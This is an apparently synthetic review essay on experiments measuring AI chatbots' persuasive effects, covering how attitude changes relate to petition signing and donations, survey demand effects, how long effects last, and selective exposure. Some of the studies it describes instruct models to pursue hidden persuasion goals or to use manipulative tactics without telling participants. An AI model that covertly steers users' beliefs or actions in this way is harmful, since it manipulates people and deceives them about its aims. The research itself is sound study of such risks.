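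Interventions evidently affect behaviour in ways other than by changing intentions, for instance by making people more confident that they can do something, so a change in intentions can't be assumed to produce half as much change in behaviour. Conner and Norman report that 15 experiments in the same meta-analysis barely changed intentions, by 0.07 on average, but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Compared with these 15, the 47 successful experiments changed intentions by an extra 0.59 and behaviour by an extra 0.16, a ratio of only 27%. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of experiments may have differed in other respects. Because Webb and Sheeran selected the 47 for their significant effects on intentions, luck may also have inflated some of those effects and made the ratio look too low.

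The ratio also differs between studies. In 87 interventions that changed attitudes, attitudes moved by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 but activity by only 0.15. Interventions had smaller effects on habitual behaviour, on behaviour that people felt they could not control, and in studies that followed people for more than about 11 weeks.

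Language models can change beliefs and behaviour in the same conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model had a hidden goal concerning public policy, finance or health, and in one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could make one commitment in principle and another involving money. The conversations changed both beliefs and behaviour compared with a control group that read one-sided information cards. The results varied between countries and topics. The model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer who only counted such tactics could misjudge the model's influence.

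### Whether the same messages come out on top

The older evidence on competing treatments is fairly encouraging, because interventions that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. Conner and Norman report that effects on intentions and effects on behaviour correlated at 0.57 across the experiments in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis. The physical activity experiments gave a similar figure, 0.50.

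In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) considered how to choose between two messages when behaviour cannot be observed beforehand. He compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. O'Keefe concluded that asking people what they intend to do is a convenient and accurate way to test messages in advance.

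His finding may be less useful for choosing between messages than it sounds, because most of the differences between messages were probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and found that standard choices, such as whether to tell a story or stress gains or losses, had little effect on persuasiveness. If two messages have almost the same effect on both attitudes and behaviour, the results agree, but they don't show how to choose the more effective message.

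Other data show no such agreement. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares real survey participants' answers with answers generated by language models. Among the real participants, support for policies and willingness to act had a correlation of 0.12 across individual responses and −0.15 across treatment effects. People who supported the policies were slightly more willing to act, but treatments that raised support more did not tend to raise willingness to act more. The correlations were stronger in the language models' answers, so researchers who test messages on simulated participants may overestimate how well attitudes predict behaviour.

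Swiss citizenship referendums offered a rare chance to check survey choices against real votes. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with details such as the applicant's age, education, country of origin and language skills, and then voted in secret. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities in 2014 to accept or reject invented applicants described by the same characteristics.

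In the real referendums, voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, reproduced this difference almost exactly. Across 21 effects of applicants' characteristics, its average error was 2 points and its largest was 9. But it underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants when they had rejected 37%.

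Accuracy also depended on the survey's format. The version most like the real leaflets, which described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph, failed to detect any penalty for origin. In that version 72% of participants accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best version, which suggests that many were answering without much thought. A separate sample of university students and staff was far less accurate, with errors of up to 28 points. Agreement between survey samples therefore does not guarantee that either one predicts real decisions.

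Hainmueller and colleagues asked participants to make the same decision that voters had made, which meets Ajzen and Fishbein's standard. Most AI persuasion experiments instead ask how strongly participants agree with a policy, so readers have to guess how those participants might act. The Swiss result is good evidence for asking about a specific choice, but weaker evidence for relying on attitude scales. The study also tested the effects of applicants' characteristics, so it does not show whether a persuasive conversation would have the same effect in a survey as in a real vote.

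### Petitions and donations after talking to an AI

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Some of its researchers also worked on the earlier UK study of 707 issues. Its two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults recruited through Prolific. Each study used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, pig farming, facial recognition and child poverty. In the treatment group, participants discussed one petition with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 for an average of seven minutes. Researchers instructed the model to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

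Participants could then sign the petition through a pop-up window. They had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and press the button to sign. They could give up at any point, and the study counted only those who completed every step. It also measured several actions involving money.

| Effect of the persuasive conversation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
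|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Chose the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Amount donated from the study bonus | +£0.08 | – |
| Clicks on a dull task to raise money (up to 100) | +2.3 | – |

The effects on signing were as large as those in many earlier experiments with canvassers or direct messages, and in some cases larger, although those experiments varied a great deal. In 2025, the effect on which charity people chose was almost as large as the effect on signing. But people gave only slightly more of their bonus and put in only slightly more effort, making 2.3 extra clicks that earned the charity about 7 pence at 3 pence per click. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

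Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether attitudes were a good guide to behaviour by comparing effects across versions of the conversation. The 2025 study used 15 versions, combining five AI models with three types of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the 2026 study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

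The eight strategies included vivid emotional appeals, making a concrete plan to act, and leading people through a series of growing commitments. Another strategy provided facts about the issue, which had worked best in the earlier UK research on attitudes, and one let the model combine all the techniques in any way. The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 pp, the planning strategy by 21.2 pp, and the growing-commitments strategy by 20.6 pp. Providing facts had the smallest effect, 16.2 pp, even though it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes.

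Self-reported learning showed a similar pattern. In the 2025 study, the versions of the conversation from which people reported learning more also tended to change attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and the effect on signing was −0.15. The 2026 figures were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. Information seems to explain much of the difference in how well chatbots change attitudes, but not in how well they get people to sign.

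The effect on petition signing grew from 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points between the two studies. New strategies cannot be the only reason, because the effect of instructing the models to give facts about the issue also rose, from about 12 to 16 points. The 2026 study used newer models and changed two of the petitions, and either could have contributed to the increase.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

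In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not clearly supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who had. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which is changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, which is getting someone who already agrees to act. A sceptic who learns something new may become less opposed but still not want to sign, while a supporter may only need to be asked.

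The size of the effects supports this explanation. In the 2026 study, the conversation raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and signing by 19.7 percentage points. If support followed a bell curve and everyone moved by the same amount, at most about 6% of people would have crossed the level of support needed to sign, whatever that level was. Roughly two-thirds or more of the increase in signing would then need some other cause. This calculation is rough, because real answers on a seven-point scale do not form a neat bell curve and some people moved more than others. The gap is still large enough to suggest that many people signed without changing their opinion much.

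A change of audience can shift the effects on attitudes and behaviour in opposite directions. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises opponents' support by 15 points and their rate of signing by 4, and raises supporters' support by 3 points and their rate of signing by 30. In a survey sample with equal numbers of each, the average effects are 9 points on support and 17 on signing. On a campaign website where 80% of visitors are already supporters, the effect on support falls to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 points, but the effect on signing rises to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.8. Someone who measured only attitudes would conclude that the chatbot was less influential on the website than in the survey.

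Ceiling effects can also hide mobilisation in studies that ask only about attitudes or intentions, as with the Canadians who were already certain to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether ceiling effects explained their results and concluded that they did not.

The finding about supporters and opponents warrants some caution, because subgroup differences are often fragile and this analysis was exploratory. But it fits well with the results on information, and it would explain why signing changed a lot when attitudes changed only a little.

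### How much the missing correlation proves

The data are too limited to show that attitude change and behaviour change are "uncorrelated", as one of the paper's headings states. Thousands of people took part, but each correlation uses one data point per version of the conversation, and there were only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other.

The usual way to measure the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of versions. For the 2025 study, the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55. For the 2026 study, the interval is −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals include a moderate negative relationship, no relationship and a fairly strong positive one. Pooling the studies gives a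 correlation of about 0.09, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.51.

Noise makes the problem worse, because random error in either set of effects pulls a correlation towards zero. As long as the errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in attitude effects and in behaviour effects that reflect real differences between versions. The results of the 2026 study allow a rough estimate for behaviour. Its test for differences between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.42, when chance alone would produce about 7. Real differences therefore made up around (22.42 − 7)/22.42 = 69% of the variation. If the share for attitudes was 90%, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.69 × 0.9) = 0.39. The 2025 study had only about 430 people per version, compared with 1,000 in 2026. If the real differences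 were equally large, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear there as about 0.31, because noise would take up a larger share of the variation in both sets of effects. After allowing for noise, even a true correlation of 0.7 remains possible.

Some errors would instead raise the correlation. The same people provided both outcomes, so a version that happened to get unusually agreeable participants would tend to score well on both. The researchers' adjustment for earlier opinions probably removes only some of this effect.

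The eight strategies also differed little in their effects on behaviour, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. Their effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support for the petition varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. One possible reason for the narrow range in signing is that every persuasive chatbot was instructed to get a signature. If the request itself produced most of the effect, the choice of strategy could not make much difference. Chatbots in an ordinary attitude experiment argue for a position without asking people to do anything, so studies that include a request cannot show whether changing attitudes without one would affect behaviour.

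The results therefore do not contradict the correlation of 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis. That analysis covered interventions from many studies, some probably much more intensive than others, and a long programme may well change both intentions and behaviour more than a leaflet does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared short conversations with capable models, which left less room for such differences. Attitude tests may thus be useful for telling strong treatments from weak ones, but of little help in choosing between several good ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for instance, found that AI's lead over professional canvassers extended from attitudes to real donations.

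Hackenburg and colleagues cite O'Keefe and Hainmueller among the researchers who showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but both found more agreement than disagreement between the two kinds of effect. Results from 23 versions of a chatbot conversation are not enough to outweigh that earlier evidence.

There is much firmer evidence that learning correlates more strongly with attitude effects than with signing. In the 2025 study, the 95% interval for the correlation between learning and attitude effects runs from about 0.65 to 0.96, and the interval for learning and signing runs from −0.61 to 0.39. The intervals do not overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Facts also performed weakly in the 2026 study, in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Together, these results are good evidence that the technique that works best for changing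 attitudes has no special advantage for getting signatures.

A campaign that wanted signatures could still have had a large effect if it had chosen its strategy by the change in attitudes. In the 2026 study, it might have chosen the facts strategy, which raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, about a third less than the 23.7 points from the combined strategy. Relying on attitudes is a more serious mistake for researchers who want to explain how AI influences behaviour, or for a regulator who assumes that a model with weak effects on attitudes is safe. Some strategies in the study produced no significant change in attitudes, yet each of these raised signing by at least 16 points.

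A proper test of the correlation would need many more versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 versions if the effects contained no noise, and about 50 if they contained as much noise as in the 2026 study. At 1,000 people per version, 50 versions would require around 50,000 participants.

### From petitions to costlier acts

A signature on a real petition is better evidence of influence than an answer on a scale, but signing is one of the easiest political acts. The petition opened on the screen participants were already using, and signing it took a few moments of time they were being paid for. Even the donations came from a bonus they had just received. The researchers describe these behaviours as requiring relatively little of participants and warn that it may be difficult to get people to engage in this way outside a paid survey.

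Acts that take more time and effort involve more steps at which people can drop out. To vote because of a conversation, someone has to remember it days or weeks later, find the time and go to the polling station. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is harder. The link between intention and behaviour is also weaker among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same act takes them more time and effort.

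Other experiments show that a message can encourage an easy action without encouraging a harder one. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes a study of 51,224 people in 60 countries, in which participants could contribute to tree planting by doing a tedious voluntary task, searching sets of numbers for certain combinations. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* describes tests of messages about what other people do, also with tree planting as an outcome. A message about working together made participants more willing than the control group to share climate information on social media, but it reduced tree planting. If the researchers had measured only sharing, they would have concluded that the message encouraged people to act.

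Multiplying the 19.7-point effect on signing by a fixed factor is therefore a poor way to estimate effects on voting or vaccination. The signing result does show that a short conversation can get people to take a real action when they can do it immediately. Many situations in deployed systems are like this, because a chatbot could put a link to a petition, a donation page or a purchase directly below its argument. For these actions, the studies may be a reasonable guide to the effect on people who finish the conversation.

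Voting is a mixed case because getting to the polling station takes effort, but choosing one candidate there takes no more effort than choosing another. For people who would vote anyway, a change in preference may therefore change their vote quite easily, as long as it lasts until election day. The Swiss referendums support this to some extent, because survey answers matched secret votes well on what influenced people's choices. Turnout is more like the petition, because many people already agree that they should vote and still don't. An experiment that measures only which candidate people prefer could give a fair idea of a chatbot's effect on regular voters and still miss its effect on supporters who usually stay at home.

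## How long effects last and whether survey answers can be trusted

Almost every attitude effect described so far comes from a question that participants answered within minutes of the conversation. They may have adjusted their answers to suit the study without changing their minds, or they may have changed their minds and then drifted back within days. Either problem would make the measured effect larger than the lasting one, but only the first would make it inaccurate at the time of the survey.

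### Demand, consistency and inattention

Experimenter demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer so as to confirm it. They are an obvious concern in AI persuasion studies. After a chatbot has spent nine minutes arguing for rent controls, participants who see the same slider about rent controls again can easily guess which way they are supposed to move it. Those who want to help, or who are anxious about getting paid, may move it a few points that way.

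The wish to look consistent works in the other direction, because someone who has just answered 30 may feel awkward about answering 50 a quarter of an hour later. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested in 2021 whether asking the same question twice distorts effects, and recommended asking twice wherever possible. Many researchers have since cited them to justify doing so. A later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

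Inattention mostly makes effects look smaller. If a message does nothing to people who ignore it, then

measured effect = share who paid attention × effect among those who paid attention

If 80% of participants pay attention and are moved by 10 percentage points on average, while the rest are unaffected, the study reports an effect of 8 points. The three problems therefore do not all bias the estimate in the same direction, and a survey figure could in principle be too low.

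### Attempts to create demand effects on purpose

The most direct way to find out how much demand matters is to make it worse and see what happens. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some of them read a version that stressed free speech. In another, they decided whether to support an attack on a country that was developing nuclear weapons, which was either a democracy or not. Beforehand, the researchers told a random part of the sample what they expected to find. They then calculated

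added demand = (treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people not told)

If the free-speech version raised tolerance by 10 points among people who didn't know the hypothesis and by 13 among people who did, demand effects would have added 3 points.

Telling participants the hypothesis had no detectable influence on the treatment effects. About a third of uninformed participants could pick the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and in the first survey an explicit statement raised that share by 14 to 19 points. In another survey, Mummolo and Peterson told some people to expect a positive effect and others a negative one, but neither group's answers shifted detectably to match. Only money made a difference, and only in some samples. A 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effect in the nuclear weapons experiment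 by 14 points among MTurk workers, but participants from the survey company Qualtrics, who seemed to pay less attention, did not respond to it.

Some people may still work out the hypothesis unaided and inflate the ordinary result. Mummolo and Peterson checked this by looking at how participants who had guessed correctly in one experiment responded in the next. The treatment effect among them was 6 points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, and 38% of people guess correctly, it would inflate the average by 0.38 × 6, or a little over 2 points. The researchers put the worst case at two to three points.

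Economists have reached similar conclusions with other methods. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed participants' beliefs about a study's purpose in opposite directions and used the resulting behaviour as upper and lower bounds on undistorted behaviour. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a 0–100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a researcher could manufacture a result by applying strong pressure in opposite directions to the two situations being compared. In a laboratory, on Prolific and on MTurk, the pressure neither removed nor reversed the true effect. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*,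 also finds that these effects are likely to have limited impact.

This reassurance extends less far to persuasive chatbots than it first seems. Participants in the older experiments usually saw one version of a short text, so to help the researchers they had to work out what the other versions said and which answer would fit the theory. Many couldn't name the hypothesis even after reading it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, relays an explanation from a researcher named Sood that demand effects look small because participants aren't paying attention. Inattention offers less protection in a study that requires people to write replies to a chatbot. Acting on the hypothesis is also much easier there, because participants only have to move towards whatever the chatbot said. The MTurk bonus shows that some people can do this when they want to.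 AI persuasion studies therefore rely mainly on most participants not caring enough about the researchers' theory to produce a sizeable demand effect. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it with a long conversation.

A demand effect of three points would reduce the 9.4 pp average in the UK study of 707 issues by about a third, and it would be as large as the whole 2.9-point gap between the two chatbots in the US election experiment. Rankings of models are safer from this problem than absolute effects. When two models argue for the same position, participants in both groups would make the same guess and adjust their answers by about the same amount, so the comparison would hardly change.

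Outside records can also help test whether survey answers are reliable. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. Participants knew from the start that they might have to follow certain creators, and 73% listed learning about the creators' effects on political attitudes among the study's likely purposes. The researchers used official turnout records to identify the 28% who said they had voted but had not. If a tendency to give socially approved answers had produced the results, the effects should have been larger in this group, but they were nearly identical to those among other participants.

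### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. Its four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants from Prolific rated one of ten British policy positions, held a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to provide facts.

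The researchers took several steps to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers to find the best amateurs. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

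| Human persuaders | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 debaters who returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups that talked with humans.

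Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the lead disappeared. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how persuasive they were.

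In a real campaign, AI's advantage depends on people being willing to read a great deal of text. The comparison between AI and human persuaders also helps in judging whether participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and everyone assigned a persuader had an equally good idea of what the study was after. A general wish to please should therefore have raised the scores of both. It could account for some of the AI's 12 or 13 point effect relative to the control group, but not easily for the gap between AI and human persuaders.

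The fourth experiment measured donations instead of slider responses. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their petition experiments that plain facts about an issue were comparatively ineffective at changing behaviour, so the model focused on what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The model persuaded more people to donate (by 6 percentage points), and those who donated also gave more.

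Participants in this design have to give up money to please someone, so the result is harder to dismiss than a change on a survey slider, though a pound received minutes earlier is easy to give away. Some people surely gave because a friendly correspondent had asked them to. That pressure is part of the effect because it comes from the persuader rather than the researchers, and a fundraising chatbot in ordinary use would exert it too.

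### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. From the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

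The 1.9 points that remained are the best evidence against the idea that people only said what the researchers wanted to hear. To do that, participants would have had to remember, after most of a year, which side a stranger had argued for, and still want to please the researchers. Careless answers can't explain the effect either, because random errors don't consistently favor the side the AI took. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had preregistered the follow-up, as they did the original experiments. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, and the AI was still more persuasive than humans after the researchers corrected for dropouts.

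However, persistence only shows that the effect wasn't entirely due to demand. Suppose that 3 of the original 12.9 points were politeness and 9.9 were real. The same 1.9 points would remain after ten months, but they would be 19% of the real effect instead of the reported 14%. The follow-up result is therefore consistent with the original effect being either entirely real or partly politeness.

An effect can be real even if it fades. The classic example is *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), by Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw. Early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, they randomised when and how heavily the incumbent's advertisements ran in different media markets, and measured opinion with a daily telephone poll of about 1,000 voters. The advertisements raised his support substantially, but most of the gain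 disappeared within a week or two. Voters had no reason to connect the poll with the advertisements, so the temporary rise is unlikely to have been a demand effect.

The data are too noisy to show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, even though the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. If the humans had also kept 14%, their effect at follow-up would have been about 1 point, well inside the interval of −1.1 to 1.9. The more interesting result is that the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. It might have been expected to, because psychologists have found that opinions fade sooner when people form them without much thought, and long replies that arrive in under a second leave little time to think of objections.

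The AI's 14.7-penny lead over the canvassers had shrunk to 1.4 pence. The upper end of the interval was 5.0 pence, so at most about a third of the lead remained. That is a poor sign for fundraisers who want regular donors, but it matters less for one-off gifts, because the charity had already received the money.

### Why one half-life does not fit

Other studies of AI conversations have followed up sooner, with quite different results. In the UK study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the US election chatbots, Vargiu and Nai found that roughly a third remained. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early OpenAI test in which AI conversations had an effect of only 0.8% on hypothetical party preference a week later, and AI audio clips had no positive effect.

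At the other extreme, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, using evidence chosen to fit that person's case. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the researchers, quoted by Nieman Lab, said the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". These figures need some caution because the study's data page, *Data from* (2024), gained correction files in September 2026 and now gives 2,044 people in the main analyses.

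To turn such results into a forecast, analysts often assume that a constant share of the effect disappears in each period, as with radioactive decay. The time it takes for half to disappear is the half-life, h, and

share left after time t = 0.5^(t/h)

Chen and colleagues (2026), for example, found that 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, which implies a half-life of just over six weeks if the effect decays at a constant rate. Ten months is about 43.5 weeks, or 8.7 periods of five weeks, so that rate would leave 0.57^8.7, or 0.75%, of the initial effect. An initial effect of 12.9 pp would fall to about 0.1 pp, but the September follow-up found 1.9 pp. The UK study's one-month figures fit worse, since even 42% retention per month would leave less than 0.02% after ten months.

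| Follow-up | Time since conversation | Share of effect left | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election chatbots | 1 month | about 33% | under 3 weeks |
| UK study of 707 issues | 1 month | 36–42% | 3 to 3.5 weeks |
| AI against expert humans | about 10 months | 14% | 15 weeks |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | about 100% | none measurable |

One explanation is that effects fade quickly at first and then level off. If 14% of a shift is permanent, perhaps because some people remember a fact they learned, and the other 86% halves every five weeks, then 57% is left after five weeks (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5) and a little over 14% after ten months. This curve fits both numbers perfectly, but that isn't evidence for the explanation, because almost any curve with two adjustable parts will fit two points. The points also come from different studies with different models and issues,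 and the 14% could be anything from about 3% to 26%. Still, the example shows that a forecast from a five-week follow-up can be too low by a factor of nearly twenty without any error in the measurement.

How long an effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. Someone who gives up a belief about the moon landing may hear nothing more about it for months, whereas news about a presidential candidate arrives every day. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written material that refuted false rumours about voter fraud. Registered voters read or discussed it shortly before the 2024 US election. Six to ten days after the vote, their belief in the rumours was still lower. Their general trust in the election had also risen at first, but no gain of that size remained. By then the winner was known, and the winner's supporters tend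 to trust the count more regardless of what they have been told. The treatment's effect on trust may not have faded by itself, but may have been outweighed by the election result.

### Timing, repetition and opposing messages

How much decay matters depends on when people have to decide. On the two-part curve above, a conversation that initially moves someone by 12.9 pp still has an effect of about 12.9 pp on election day if it is held the day before, but 4.6 pp if held ten weeks earlier and 1.8 pp if held ten months earlier. A campaign would therefore use its chatbot in the last few days, and an estimate based on a one-month follow-up would understate its effect. The US election experiment took place in late summer 2024, according to Science News, so even its second survey came well before the November vote. For opinions that aren't tied to a decision on a fixed date, such as whether vaccines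 are safe, the level at which the curve flattens is more useful, but it is also the part of the curve researchers know least about.

Repeated contact could keep an effect from fading. If each conversation adds an amount e, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total approaches

e / (1 − r)

With a half-life of five weeks and one conversation a week, r is 0.87, so conversations that each add 1 point would build up to a total of nearly 8. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at about 2. This assumes that the twentieth conversation persuades as well as the first, which seems doubtful, since the arguments run out and people get bored. Nobody has properly measured whether it does. Participants in the expert study could return for several sessions, but within each experiment they got a new issue every time.

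In an election, opponents can respond, perhaps with their own chatbot. Linegar and colleagues ran one of the few tests of whether effects persist after a response. After the refutations, everyone in their study, including the control group, read two real published articles that made the false claims. The treatment still reduced belief in the rumours. But two short articles are mild opposition, and the refutations had prepared people for exactly those claims.

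An opponent can also attack a chatbot's credibility instead of rebutting its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants received a warning about ChatGPT's bias before a three-round conversation about mistaken beliefs in economics. The warning made the model less persuasive, even though nothing limited how convincing its arguments could be. Such a warning takes far less effort than rebutting a chatbot claim by claim, so a rival campaign would have good reason to repeat it.

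## Forced exposure and chosen exposure

The effects described so far were measured in people who had to read a message or hold a conversation to finish a paid study. Outside a study, most exposure to persuasion is chosen. People can skip a message, ignore it or never look for it, and most messages fail in one of these ways before anyone considers their arguments.

Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, asked why experiments found larger attitude changes than surveys of real audiences did. Part of his answer was that an experiment delivers the message to everyone in the treatment group, whereas people in a real audience choose whether to listen. If a party's broadcast draws mostly its own supporters, it will convert few opponents, however good it is.

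### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller turned this into a model of public opinion. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as a process with two steps. A person receives a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. So

chance of changing one's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

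The same trait can raise one of these chances and lower the other. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but also resist more of them. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Zaller expected moderately aware people to be the easiest to influence, because they hear the message but can't easily argue against it.

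| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

A survey that shows everyone the message measures only whether people accept it. In such a survey, people with low interest in politics would appear twice as persuadable as people with medium interest, although in ordinary life they change their minds less than half as often. A campaign that used the survey to choose its audience would target the people who are hardest to reach.

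Zaller (2012) judged in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core of his model had held up after twenty years. But he conceded that he had overstated the importance of what it explains, the positions people state in surveys.

### Offered, taken up and forced

Suppose a campaign offers voters a conversation with a chatbot, and a share p of them accept. "The effect of the chatbot" could then mean any of three averages.

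The effect of the offer is the average change across everyone the campaign contacted, including those who ignored it. (Medical researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect.) The effect among takers, T, is the average change among people who held the conversation. The forced-exposure effect is the average change if everyone had to hold it, and this is what a survey experiment estimates. It includes D, the effect the conversation would have on the people who would normally decline:

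forced-exposure effect = p × T + (1 − p) × D

If the offer alone does nothing to the people who decline it,

effect of the offer = p × T

A tempting shortcut is to take the effect from a survey and multiply it by the share of people who engage. Subtracting this from the true effect of the offer leaves an error of

p × T − p × (forced-exposure effect) = p × (1 − p) × (T − D)

The error is zero when T equals D, meaning that people who engage are on average as persuadable as people who don't. In the next table, the survey effect is 8 percentage points (pp) and 20% of people accept the offer, so the shortcut always gives 1.6 pp.

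| Who accepts the offer | Effect among takers | Effect on decliners, if forced | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of people | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Curious, undecided people | 16 | 6 | 3.2 |
| People who already agree | 2 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

The survey result is the same in every row, but the shortcut gives half the true figure when the people who engage are curious and four times the true figure when they already agree.

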